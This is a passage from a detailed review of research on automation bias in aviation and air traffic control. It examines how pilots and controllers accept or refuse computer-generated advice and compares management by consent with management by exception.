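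Nearly all the 747 pilots who looked at a false label failed to notice that it was false, while only about a quarter of the 757 pilots who opened the relevant computer page missed the error there. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but a pilot usually opens a page to answer a question, while a glance at a familiar label may be little more than habit. Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it, and that people can be aware of information they have not looked at directly.

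A 2020 review for NASA, co-written by Mumaw, treats monitoring as "sense making" instead of scanning. On this view, pilots use their knowledge of the aircraft and the situation to predict what an instrument should show, and they investigate when the reading is very different. This agrees with Olson and Sarter's explanation, but the two are not fully independent because Mumaw had worked with Sarter on the eye-tracking experiment.

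Van de Merwe and colleagues (2012), whose experiment Sarter also reviews, provide some evidence from outside this group. Twelve Airbus A320 pilots flew a simulated flight with a pause in the middle, when the researchers told them that a malfunction would follow but not what it would be. Before the pause, the pilots looked mostly at the main flight and navigation displays. Afterwards they concentrated on the display that monitors the aircraft's systems, and the crews that searched in a more structured way found the fuel leak and dealt with it faster and more accurately. The warning gave the pilots a reason to look at that display, which a pilot approving an apparently routine clearance does not have.

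## Why do pilots accept a poor recommendation they could have checked?

The pilots who missed the deleted altitude limits had to predict what the automation would do. In other experiments the job looked easier, because the computer recommended a route or diagnosed a fault and the pilots had access to the evidence against it, but many still accepted the bad advice.

Pilots may not have searched for the evidence, because accepting the recommendation takes less effort. Or they may have found it but weighed it badly, for example by judging other options more strictly than the one the computer recommended. Both are forms of automation bias. Pilots may also have reasonably relied on a source that is usually right. This leads to many good approvals and an occasional bad one, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

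### A route between two thunderstorms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots used a program that drew weather and possible routes on a map and calculated how much time and fuel each route would take. It could display the current weather or a one-hour forecast.

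Pilots were randomly assigned to one of three versions, ten to each. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in details such as altitudes and fuel. The request version had the same drawing tool, but also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as the case began, which avoided all the turbulence and rain in the forecast.

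Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. Case 3, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the one in which the software's model of the weather was inadequate. The software treated forecasts as facts and suggested an eastern route that ran between two large, severe thunderstorms and extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, so the two storms could have grown together and closed the gap. Layton and colleagues considered a western route more reasonable. Pilots with the request version got the eastern route if they asked for no turbulence or rain, and the western route if they would accept a little of each.

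| Number of pilots, out of ten | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: chose a slower route than the computer's | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one general direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the counts were only four and one. If five of the 20 pilots compared would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would still split them four to one, or more unevenly, about 30% of the time. The automatic and request versions differed by only one pilot, so Case 3 provides almost no evidence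 that an unrequested suggestion is worse than a requested one.

Case 1 is much better evidence that suggestions influence pilots. Nine in ten pilots chose the computer's route with either version that could suggest it, compared with two in ten of those who drew their own, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But nothing was wrong with the computer's route, so the experiment shows that suggestions influence pilots and makes it plausible that they also lead pilots to choose bad routes.

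### How a suggestion changed what pilots thought about

The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so we can follow how they reached their decisions. In Case 1, a line of storms lay across a flight from Portland towards Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north of it. At one point they could either continue east, well clear of the storm, or start turning south towards the destination. The computer's route turned south, which saved fuel but passed closer to the storm.

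The ten pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg separately. To choose this one, they zoomed in on the map and saw how near the storm was. That led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six took a more cautious path. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 looked at the whole route on the national map and decided it was fine without examining this leg closely. One of them checked the arrival time and fuel, found both satisfactory, and accepted the suggestion.

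The suggestion also narrowed the pilots' search for routes. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group worked out routes both north and south of the storm, but none of the other 20 did. Half the pilots with the automatic version never displayed the network of air routes, which they would have needed to compare particular paths.

Pilots in Case 3 kept searching even when they had a suggestion. All 30 pilots looked at the radar weather, and nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out at least one alternative in a different direction, more than in either of the other groups. Four of those ten still chose the eastern route.

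Several of them created a western route, then rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They accepted the computer's route because they had no other. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects: a person rejects an option for failing on one criterion, without comparing the options as a whole.

One of these pilots rejected a western route and went back to the computer's plan because turbulence was predicted up to 29,000 feet. After the experiment, he said he would prefer a western route to the one he had chosen. Another pilot, using the request version, found moderate turbulence on a leg of his own western route and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He kept the route, knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed.

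The check these pilots made was also less independent than it looks. The computer had selected the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence or rain along it. Pilots who compared the two routes by forecast turbulence were using the same forecast and one of the same criteria, so the eastern route was bound to look better. To find the fault, they had to ask how far to trust the forecast. The pilots who accepted the suggestion showed no sign of asking that, though they may have considered it without saying so.

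Biased weighing therefore explains Case 3 better than a failure to search does. But the computer wasn't the only source of the problem, because the sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had no suggestion to accept. He picked each navigation point by its distance from the nearest storm, and these choices led him east without his comparing east with west. He was also looking at the forecast instead of the current weather, which was what mattered that early in the flight. Afterwards he too said that the western route was clearly better.

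Layton and colleagues object to "overreliance" as an explanation because a designer can't learn from it what went wrong. In their account, drawing a route leg by leg made pilots look at a particular part of the map, and seeing the storm there led them to consider uncertainty. Drawing would not help in a case where the important evidence lay elsewhere. They had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised that Case 1 would show this. They admit that they, like the pilots, had overlooked the uncertain weather in that case.

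They later repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and help crews change them. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the dispatchers' experiment as identical to the pilots'. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined the two groups and concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. So the timing of advice may matter as well as its content.

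Including dispatchers makes the finding more general, because they do a different job from pilots. But the evidence is still limited, since both groups used the same tool in the same experiment, and only one of its four cases contained a poor suggestion. Smith and colleagues apply their conclusion to a common design strategy. Designers know that their software will fail in situations they did not foresee, so they have a person make the final decision as a "safety valve". This strategy assumes that the person's judgement remains independent of the software's.

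### An engine fire that was not there

Evidence that people fail to search comes from other experiments. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that prompted them to respond to events, and half had only the instruments. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told those with the computer that it was highly reliable but not infallible.

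According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the students followed false prompts about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted them. The computer also failed to prompt for some events that the instruments showed plainly. Students with the computer missed about 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%.

The missed events are the clearest evidence that students failed to check the instruments. When the computer gave no prompt, there was no recommendation to overrate, and the students only had to read the instruments. The group without the computer did this almost perfectly, while those with it had apparently stopped looking, or looked much less often. The 65% is harder to interpret because it includes both students who never checked the instruments and students who checked but believed the computer anyway.

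The students knew that they had a perfect source in front of them, so the accuracy of the recommendations cannot excuse these errors. They may still have thought that checking that source was not worth the effort. They were also laboratory volunteers who risked nothing by being wrong, and they had none of a pilot's training in monitoring instruments.

Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic test, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998. Pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the crew-alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although Aviation Today reports that the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators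 of a fire.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but didn't follow it, so better training in it would probably not have helped much. This is close to the inert knowledge that Olson describes, although recalling the rule in a questionnaire is much easier than applying it during a fire warning.

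Some pilots also remembered signs of fire that the simulator had not shown them. They may have expected these signs and thought they saw them, as a pilot who monitors by expectation might. In that case, they weighed evidence that did not exist. Or they may have pieced the memory together later, assuming they would not have shut down an engine without good evidence, in which case they may never have looked for any. Either way, asking operators afterwards whether they checked is a poor way to find out. The flight-planning records are more trustworthy here because pilots described their thinking at the time.

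Skitka suggested several reasons why a computer might make people check less. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They also tend to work less hard in a group than alone and feel less responsible for a shared task, and she thought they might treat the computer as another member of the group. Each of these would make people search less for evidence. She also suggested that people defer to the computer as an authority, which would affect how they weigh evidence they have already seen. The error rates alone do not show which of these reasons was at work.

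Aviation Today also mentions a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Pilots working from paper have to look at the instruments to complete each item, so the difference is what one would expect if crews use automation instead of searching for information themselves.

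### Advice that was worse than no advice

In the false-fire experiment, every pilot received the misleading message, so we can't tell how well they would have done without it. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) included that comparison. Each of its 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which the aircraft encountered icing.

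The right response to ice on an aircraft depends on where it forms. Ice on the wings can make them stall, and the pilot normally recovers by lowering the nose. Ice on the tail can cause a different kind of stall that pushes the nose down, and the pilot has to pull it back up. A wrong diagnosis can therefore lead the pilot to do the opposite of what is needed.

Nine pilots had no decision aid. Another nine had a status display, which shows the condition the system has detected. The last nine had a command display, which shows what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder also varied whether the information was accurate, whether the pilots were familiar with the type of icing, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was on.

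Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing better, but with inaccurate information they did worse than pilots who had no aid. A pilot who ignored the bad advice should have done about as well as one with no aid, so the advice must have led some pilots to neglect or misread how the aircraft was handling, which they could presumably still feel.

Inaccurate information did the most harm when it came from a command display or when the icing was unfamiliar. The displays may differ because working out a response is itself a kind of check. A pilot who reads on a status display that there is ice on the tail still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with tail ice. A command display gives an instruction, which the pilot can carry out without thinking about where the ice is. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that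 status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable, because they seem less vulnerable to automation bias.

The effect of unfamiliar icing is more ambiguous. Pilots who do not recognise a condition have less knowledge to check the advice against, so it's sensible for them to give the advice more weight. Wrong advice will then harm their performance more, even if their reasoning is faultless. Sarter and Schroeder's comparison is good evidence that bad advice does harm, but weaker evidence about why pilots follow it. With nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference between displays is also uncertain.

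### When relying on the computer is reasonable

The flight-planning experiment also shows why a sensible person might accept a computer's advice. In Case 2, pilots could avoid a line of storms by going north or south. The storm to the south looked smaller, but that way had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, and three in that group never displayed the winds on the map. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. All ten pilots with the automatic version chose the computer's northern route.

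The same influence that probably hurt pilots in Case 3 therefore helped them in Case 2. Compared with drawing alone, the automatic version kept four more pilots in ten off a worse route when its suggestion was good, and put three more in ten on a worse route when its suggestion was poor. Let *q* be the share of suggestions that are good, *G* the cost of the worse route in a case like Case 2, and *H* the cost in a case like Case 3. The suggestions are worth having if

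0.4*qG* > 0.3(1 − *q*)*H*.

If *H* and *G* were equal, the suggestions would only have to be good about 43% of the time. But losing eight minutes is much less serious than flying between two severe thunderstorms. If *H* were 50 times *G*, the suggestions would have to be good more than 97% of the time. The figures 0.4 and 0.3 each come from groups of ten pilots, so they are very rough, but the comparison shows that the required percentage depends heavily on how much harm a bad suggestion does.

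Before Case 3, pilots with the automatic version had seen two suggestions, both reasonable. That gave them some reason to trust the computer, but not much, and most of them didn't simply trust it, because they created an alternative. Reasonable reliance would explain why a pilot skipped the comparison, but not why one made it, chose the eastern route, and then said that he preferred the western one.

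In the case of the engine fire, a pilot might check the other indicators, find nothing, and still be right to act on the message. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 out of 100 fire messages are genuine and five are false. If one genuine fire in ten produces no other visible sign, then 9.5 genuine messages and five false ones will come without supporting evidence, so about two in three of these unsupported messages are genuine. If only one genuine fire in 100 produces no other sign, about one in six is genuine. A pilot who believed the one-in-ten figure could defend shutting down the engine.

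The pilots in the experiment said it would be safer not to shut down the engine on the message alone, so they were wrong by their own standard. Their false memories of other signs also count against the idea that their reliance was reasonable, since a pilot who had deliberately decided to act on one message would not have needed other signs.

### How closely these tasks resemble management by consent

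The automatic version of the flight planner is the closest match to management by consent, because the computer proposed a complete plan without being asked and the plan took effect only if the pilot chose it. The pilots were not under great time pressure. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training, which left up to about 20 minutes for each case.

It differs from strict consent because the experiment ended when the pilot announced a decision, and no machine carried it out. The pilots also had more choices than accepting or refusing. Their instructions said they could accept the original route or the computer's, or develop their own. The request version is further from consent, since the pilot had to ask for a proposal and had some control over what it would be. The sketching version involved no proposal and serves only as a comparison.

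The icing displays and the false fire message are weaker matches for management by consent. A command display gives something like a proposal, but the pilot carries it out, which corresponds to level 4 on Sheridan's scale. A status display or a fire message only gives a diagnosis, and the pilot has to decide what to do. The false prompts given to the students resemble the command display, but the events without a prompt have no counterpart in management by consent, because the students had nothing to approve.

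In some of these tasks, pilots had more opportunity to catch the error than formal consent provides. Shutting down an engine by hand gives a pilot a little time to reconsider. If a single keypress authorised the machine to do it, the pilot would lose that time, as did the pilots whose accepted clearances loaded automatically. The almost unanimous response to the false fire message is therefore a bad sign for consent, even though the task did not involve it.

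Refusing a proposal could also leave the pilot with an unsolved problem. In Case 3, the original route led directly into a thunderstorm that reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. A pilot who turned down the eastern route needed another plan, and several of the pilots who accepted it had just rejected the only other plan they had.

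## How do controllers handle proposed solutions to traffic conflicts?

A controller who refuses a resolution advisory usually has several workable solutions to choose from, unlike the pilots who had just rejected their only other route. Controllers may therefore refuse a safe advisory because they prefer another solution, as well as by mistake, and several experiments have focused on these refusals.

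### Two aircraft and eight minutes

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, one heading east and the other north, and both will reach the same point in eight minutes. Controllers must keep cruising aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so software that projects the two tracks forward will predict a traffic conflict. It might then propose a turn or a change of altitude or speed.

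At this stage, the northbound aircraft needs to turn left by only about eight degrees to pass behind the other with more than five miles to spare. If the controller waits until four minutes remain, the turn has to be about 15 degrees, and with two minutes left it has to be about 30. (These figures ignore the time the aircraft takes to turn.) Slowing down is less practical, since the northbound aircraft would have to fly about 12% slower for the whole eight minutes. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, explains that aircraft at high altitude fly close to their performance limits and have little room to change speed.

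The controller could also turn the eastbound aircraft, or send the northbound one in front instead of behind. All of these can be safe. But a faulty advisory might resolve this conflict by steering one of the aircraft into the path of a third. To catch that fault, the controller has to check other traffic besides the two aircraft in the advisory.

Many of the tools in everyday use only predict conflicts. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes two. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe also uses the flight plan and can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Controllers can also use it to test a change of their own before issuing it. This is the reverse of management by consent, because the person makes the proposal and the machine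 checks it.

Experimental aids also propose the solution. *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and SA*, by Trapsilawati and Chen, describes one that gives the controller a manoeuvre two minutes before the conflict. In the invented example, the controller would need the 30-degree turn by then and would have little time to work out an alternative.

### When the aid is wrong

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified, experienced controllers in a simulation of free flight, with an aid that helped them detect traffic conflicts. The controllers did not have to approve solutions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about consent. It is still relevant because a controller who has not understood the traffic will find it hard to judge a proposal to change it.

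In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular traffic conflict without it. Inaccurate icing information had a similar effect on pilots. The controllers had the skill to find the conflict, since they found it more often by themselves, but the aid made them less likely to use that skill. This result comes from a single conflict, though, and an aid might do more or less harm with a different one.

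A later experiment is closer to management by consent because its aid proposed resolutions as well as detecting traffic conflicts. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) tested 24 participants in medium or high traffic. The participants worked with a reliable aid, with an unreliable aid and a short or long time allowance, and manually. The researchers concluded that the aid would help at both traffic levels despite being imperfect, as long as its reliability stayed above a threshold.

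In another paper, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) reported that both professional controllers and novices benefited. Their participants had a second aid, a display of the aircraft's vertical profiles. Both aids improved performance and awareness of the situation, even when the advisories were imperfect. The display may have let controllers check the advisories independently. If so, an aid without such a display may help less than these results suggest.

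These findings are compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's, because an aid can improve a controller's average performance and still make faults harder to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller working alone resolves 85 in 100 traffic conflicts well. With an aid, the controller resolves 95 in 100 well when the advice is right, but only 40 in 100 when it is wrong. If the advice is right nine times in ten, the average rises to 89.5. An employer who looked only at that average would not see that the controller does less than half as well with wrong advice as with no aid at all.

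Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies of imperfect automation in various tasks to estimate how reliable an aid has to be before it improves average performance. They put the break-even point at 65% correct, but the studies varied a lot, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

It is also hard to tell whether a tool meets that standard. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which are heading for a traffic conflict. It gives 20 warnings, eight of them correct, and misses the other two conflicts. It is right about 986 of the 1,000 pairs, which makes it 98.6% reliable. But 978 of those are pairs it correctly ignored, many of which may have been far apart. If we leave them out, the tool is right in only eight cases out of 22, or 36%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with Conflict Probe. Its reliability was well above the break-even range if they counted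 all the pairs it correctly ignored, and below the range if they counted none.

Management by consent needs a different measure, the share of the machine's proposals that are sound, because a controller only has to approve or refuse the proposals it makes. In the example, the nearest equivalent is the share of warnings that were correct, 40%. Rein and colleagues looked for a break-even point on this measure too, but found no reliable relationship between it and performance in the 12 studies. A designer therefore can't use the 65% figure to work out how many faulty proposals controllers can cope with.

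Trapsilawati, Li and Yisi, who reviewed 35 studies in 2023, say there has been little research on how controllers detect and resolve traffic conflicts, and even less on the human side of it.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Acceptance problems had thwarted several earlier attempts to introduce advanced resolution aids, and Carl Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst wondered whether controllers were biased against automation however well it performed. In an experiment, they pretended to have a machine that solved traffic conflicts exactly as each controller would, and tested whether the controllers accepted its advice.

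Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve handled en-route traffic, three were finishing their training and one worked in a tower. They were fairly inexperienced, with an average of 2.5 years in the job. In the first week, each controller worked through 16 two-minute scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained one planned conflict, with other aircraft added as a distraction. The researchers created the 16 scenarios from four originals, making four versions of each by rotating it and renaming its entry and exit points.

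The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the controllers' solutions into advisories. When the controllers returned, an "automated" aid advised them on the same traffic conflicts. Half the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which also worked but involved a different aircraft, a different kind of change or a turn in the other direction. The controllers said afterwards they had not recognised their own solutions.

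Each advisory came with a beep, a line or ring on the display that showed the new heading or speed, and buttons to accept or reject it. If the controller accepted, the change took effect at once; otherwise, the advisory disappeared on rejection and the controller could do something else.

The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also gave their own solutions higher ratings and answered them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. So the match between the machine's way of working and the controller's, which Westin calls strategic conformance, made a clear difference. But controllers still refused their own solutions 64 times out of 256. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61, which makes little difference.)

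Controllers had 15 seconds to answer, under management by consent in one condition and management by exception in the other. Westin and his colleagues detected no difference between the conditions and combined them. That isn't surprising, because controllers usually answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out. The acceptance rates therefore reflect almost entirely explicit decisions in both conditions.

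This result is at odds with some other research on authority. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, cite studies in various fields showing that people accept automation less as it gains authority over decisions. Bekier's "tipping point" is based on the same idea. But someone who would object to a system that acts by itself may not object to a particular turn it suggests. The Shannon controllers were judging turns, and they had time to veto any of them.

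### Why controllers refused solutions that worked

All the advisories in the Shannon experiment were workable, so every refusal counts as a wrong refusal in the table of four outcomes. There were 175 refusals in 512 decisions, or 34%. If controllers in service refused sound advisories at that rate, and ten in every 1,000 advisories were faulty, they would refuse about 339 sound ones. Even if they also refused all ten faulty ones, fewer than 3% of their refusals would be justified. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show by itself that controllers are vigilant.

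But the controllers were not necessarily making mistakes. The researchers had told them that an advisory would always solve the traffic conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. A controller could therefore refuse an advisory without thinking anything was wrong with it. The refusals mostly measure how often controllers wanted to do something else when they were invited to and had little reason not to.

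This also makes it less strange that they refused their own solutions. They had handled the traffic by hand before they saw any advice and may have learned better solutions in the meantime, so one found in a hurry in the first week might have looked poor in the fourth. Westin suggests that some replays were bad matches for this sort of reason. Controllers took longer to refuse a colleague's solution (7.2 seconds) than one of their own (6.0), although one would expect them to dismiss an unfamiliar solution more quickly. The replays they refused may have been ones they now thought were obviously poor.

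A follow-up with Swedish controllers supports this explanation. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 controllers the same traffic conflict four times, disguised among other scenarios. As in the invented example, two aircraft were crossing at right angles. Seven controllers always sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. They were much less consistent about the details, and only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time.

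A controller can therefore have a stable general strategy and still choose a different aircraft or a different turn from one day to the next. The Shannon researchers defined a match by the aircraft and the turn, so a controller who refused a replay may have been varying no more than usual.

Controllers' stated preferences were also a poor guide to how they solved conflicts. In seven controllers' solutions, aircraft A always passed behind aircraft B. But when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none said they would send A behind B, and four said they would send B behind A. A personal aid built from interviews would have misjudged how these controllers solve this conflict.

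Controllers may also have rejected advisories because they came from a machine, not because of the solution itself. To test this, Westin and colleagues told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted nearly all of them, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two supposed sources. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. These five controllers may have a mild prejudice against machines, but it did not affect what they did.

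### When controllers accepted more

The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of their 20 advisories. Two agreed on the questionnaire that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and one commented that he or she had followed all the suggestions and "had no reason to distrust them". Like the Shannon controllers, all five knew that every advisory would work, so accepting all of them was a reasonable way to do the job. They averaged nearly nine years of experience and behaved quite differently from the younger group at Shannon under very similar instructions.

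Nine Swedish trainees fell in between. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories (77.8%) that matched their own solutions and 12 of 18 (66.7%) that did not. As at Shannon, they accepted matching advisories more often, but the difference was two advisories and was not statistically significant.

So controllers' general willingness to accept advice can differ a lot between groups. We can't say whether experience caused the difference, because the groups were small, worked in different countries and had somewhat different equipment. The experienced controllers are the more worrying group for anyone who relies on consent as a safeguard, because their doubts did not lead them to refuse, and a faulty advisory is stopped only if someone who doubts it refuses it.

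The amount of traffic had a clearer effect. The Shannon controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, so heavy traffic raised acceptance about as much as a matching solution did. They also answered slightly faster in busy scenarios (5.1 seconds compared with 5.7), though the difference could be due to chance.

Westin and his colleagues suspected "premature closure", which means settling on an answer before evaluating it fully. The controllers' ratings offer some support for this. In quiet traffic, controllers rated their colleagues' solutions well below their own. In busy traffic the gap was about half as large, as one would expect if they were not examining the advisories closely enough to tell the difference. But the change in the gap was only a trend, and busy controllers also had a good reason to accept more advisories, because finding an alternative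 takes effort that is harder to spare when many other aircraft need attention.

Refusing an advisory is also harder when it arrives late. Controllers took 6.9 seconds on average to refuse one, and the simulator ran at four times normal speed, so the aircraft flew on for the equivalent of 28 seconds. That delay hardly matters when eight minutes remain, but it takes up nearly a quarter of the time when only two remain, and the controller still has to think of another solution. An aid that gives its advice late will therefore push controllers towards accepting it, whether or not it is sound.

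### Advice from trained models

The Shannon controllers were responding to recordings of people. MAHALO, an EU-funded project, later tested advisories that came from machine learning, or at least imitated it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed the results of 18 Italians, who averaged 21 years of experience, and 14 Swedes, who averaged 17. Both groups were much more experienced than the Shannon controllers.

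Each controller first solved 36 traffic conflicts by hand. A few weeks later, they supervised a software agent that did the routine work and advised them on conflicts. Some of the advice followed the controller's own habits, and some followed the habits of the group. The rest came from an optimising program that had not learned from controllers and was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

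The researchers had intended to rely more on machine learning to produce the personal advice, but they had only six examples of each controller's solution to each scenario, too few to train a stable model. They therefore built the personal models themselves by looking for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left, so the researchers often had no single habit to copy.

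Controllers could accept the advice unchanged or "nudge" the heading by a few degrees before accepting it. They could also turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers had a button to reject the advice completely. These options are more realistic than a choice between accepting and refusing, and they let researchers distinguish small corrections from refusals, which the Shannon experiment could not do. A controller who likes a proposal except for five degrees of heading can correct it here, but would have to refuse it under strict consent. Some of the refusals at Shannon may have been of this kind.

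The best advice differed between the two countries. The table shows one scenario that both groups worked through. The lower three rows show how much, on average, controllers changed the advice's target distance between the aircraft.

| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the optimising program aimed for | 6.6 miles | 10.7 miles |
| Average change to personal advice | 1.62 miles | 0.70 miles |
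| Average change to group advice | 1.52 miles | 1.45 miles |
| Average change to optimised advice | 0.54 miles | 2.02 miles |

In Italy, controllers changed the optimised advice least and agreed with it most, even though it was not based on their own habits. In the first Swedish scenario, controllers changed it more than the other two kinds of advice, although the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. In the second Swedish scenario, the optimised advice was clearly the least popular.

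The likely explanation is that "optimised" meant something different in each country. In Italy the program gave its advice about 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a small turn that left the aircraft between six and eight miles apart. In Sweden its advice came more than a minute later and left them more than ten miles apart, twice the required distance. Controllers seem to have liked an efficient, early solution and disliked a late one that left much more space than required. If so, the quality of the advice mattered more to them than whether it was personal. The Shannon experiment could not show this, because it never offered controllers a solution designed to be better than their own.

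MAHALO also varied how much information the display showed. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. At the next, they also saw which headings and speeds were blocked by the other aircraft. At the highest, they saw a text explanation of the solution and of how far apart it would keep the two aircraft. The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice they could understand. More information had no overall effect of its own, and if anything controllers responded slightly worse.

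Westin and colleagues offer a sensible reason. Controllers who can see what distance the advice aims for can also see when it differs from the one they would have chosen. The researchers divided the controllers into those who usually left about the same distance as the optimising program and those who did not. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, half of the first group left the advised distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the second group changed it by 2.57 miles. The explanation apparently helped controllers act on their own preferences, which pleased some of them but not others.

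A lower acceptance rate does not mean that an explanation has failed, because a controller who understands a bad proposal ought to refuse it. MAHALO can't show whether explanations help controllers do this, because it recorded how they responded to the advice without testing whether they could detect a dangerous proposal. It also does not show whether the controllers' changes were improvements. Reducing a ten-mile gap saves some flying but also reduces the safety margin.

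### Which way controllers err

Controllers can refuse good advice or rely too much on automation, but the experiments do not establish how often they do either. The Shannon controllers refused a third of the sound advice they received, most often in quiet traffic and when the solution was not their own. But their instructions encouraged them to be choosy, so some of those refusals are hard to call errors. The evidence of too much reliance comes from one traffic conflict that Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers detected less well with an inaccurate aid, and from experienced controllers who accepted sound advice against their own judgement.

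Both errors, refusing sound advice and approving faulty advice, could come from a single standard that changes with workload. A controller with time to spare may demand a solution as good as his or her own, while a busy one accepts anything that looks workable. If so, heavy traffic would reduce wrong refusals but increase missed faults. At Shannon, refusals of sound advice fell by about 18 percentage points when traffic was heavy. Suppose that controllers would refuse 90% of faulty advisories in quiet traffic, and that this figure fell by the same amount in heavy traffic. Missed faults would then rise from 10% to 28%.

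If busy controllers accept more advisories because the machine's solution saves them work, they may still check it for safety as carefully as before and only stop comparing it with their own ideas. Testing this would require an experiment that mixes sound and faulty advisories in both quiet and busy traffic. Trapsilawati and colleagues came closest, and found that an imperfect aid still helped in heavy traffic. This is somewhat reassuring about controllers' overall performance, but not about how many faults they miss.

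## Does asking for consent work better than letting the machine act unless stopped?

Operators approve faulty proposals under management by consent, but they might stop even fewer faults under management by exception. Testing this requires giving similar people the same proposals under both arrangements. Olson and Sarter's simulator study included only consent, so it doesn't show whether the pilots would have handled the same faults better or worse under exception. The Shannon experiment included both, but the controllers nearly always answered before their 15 seconds ran out, so the machine rarely acted on their silence.

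Two NASA experiments come at the question less directly, by varying how much of the work of resolving traffic conflicts the automation did.

### Three times the traffic

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed an algorithm to resolve traffic conflicts and send the clearances to aircraft by data link, eventually without a controller. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) compared the algorithm with people at the traffic level of the time, at double that level and at triple. Conflicts rise roughly with the square of traffic, so the half-hour runs contained about eight at the lowest level, about 32 at double and between 61 and 73 at triple.

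The nine participants were four retired controllers, four pilots who had recently graduated in aviation and a student preparing for controller training. In the manual condition they worked out their own solutions. In the interactive condition they could also ask the algorithm for a solution and then accept, change or reject it. This is a form of management by consent in which the algorithm makes proposals only on request. In the third condition the algorithm resolved everything with no operator to overrule it, so this was full automation rather than management by exception.

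The table gives the average number of times per run that two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

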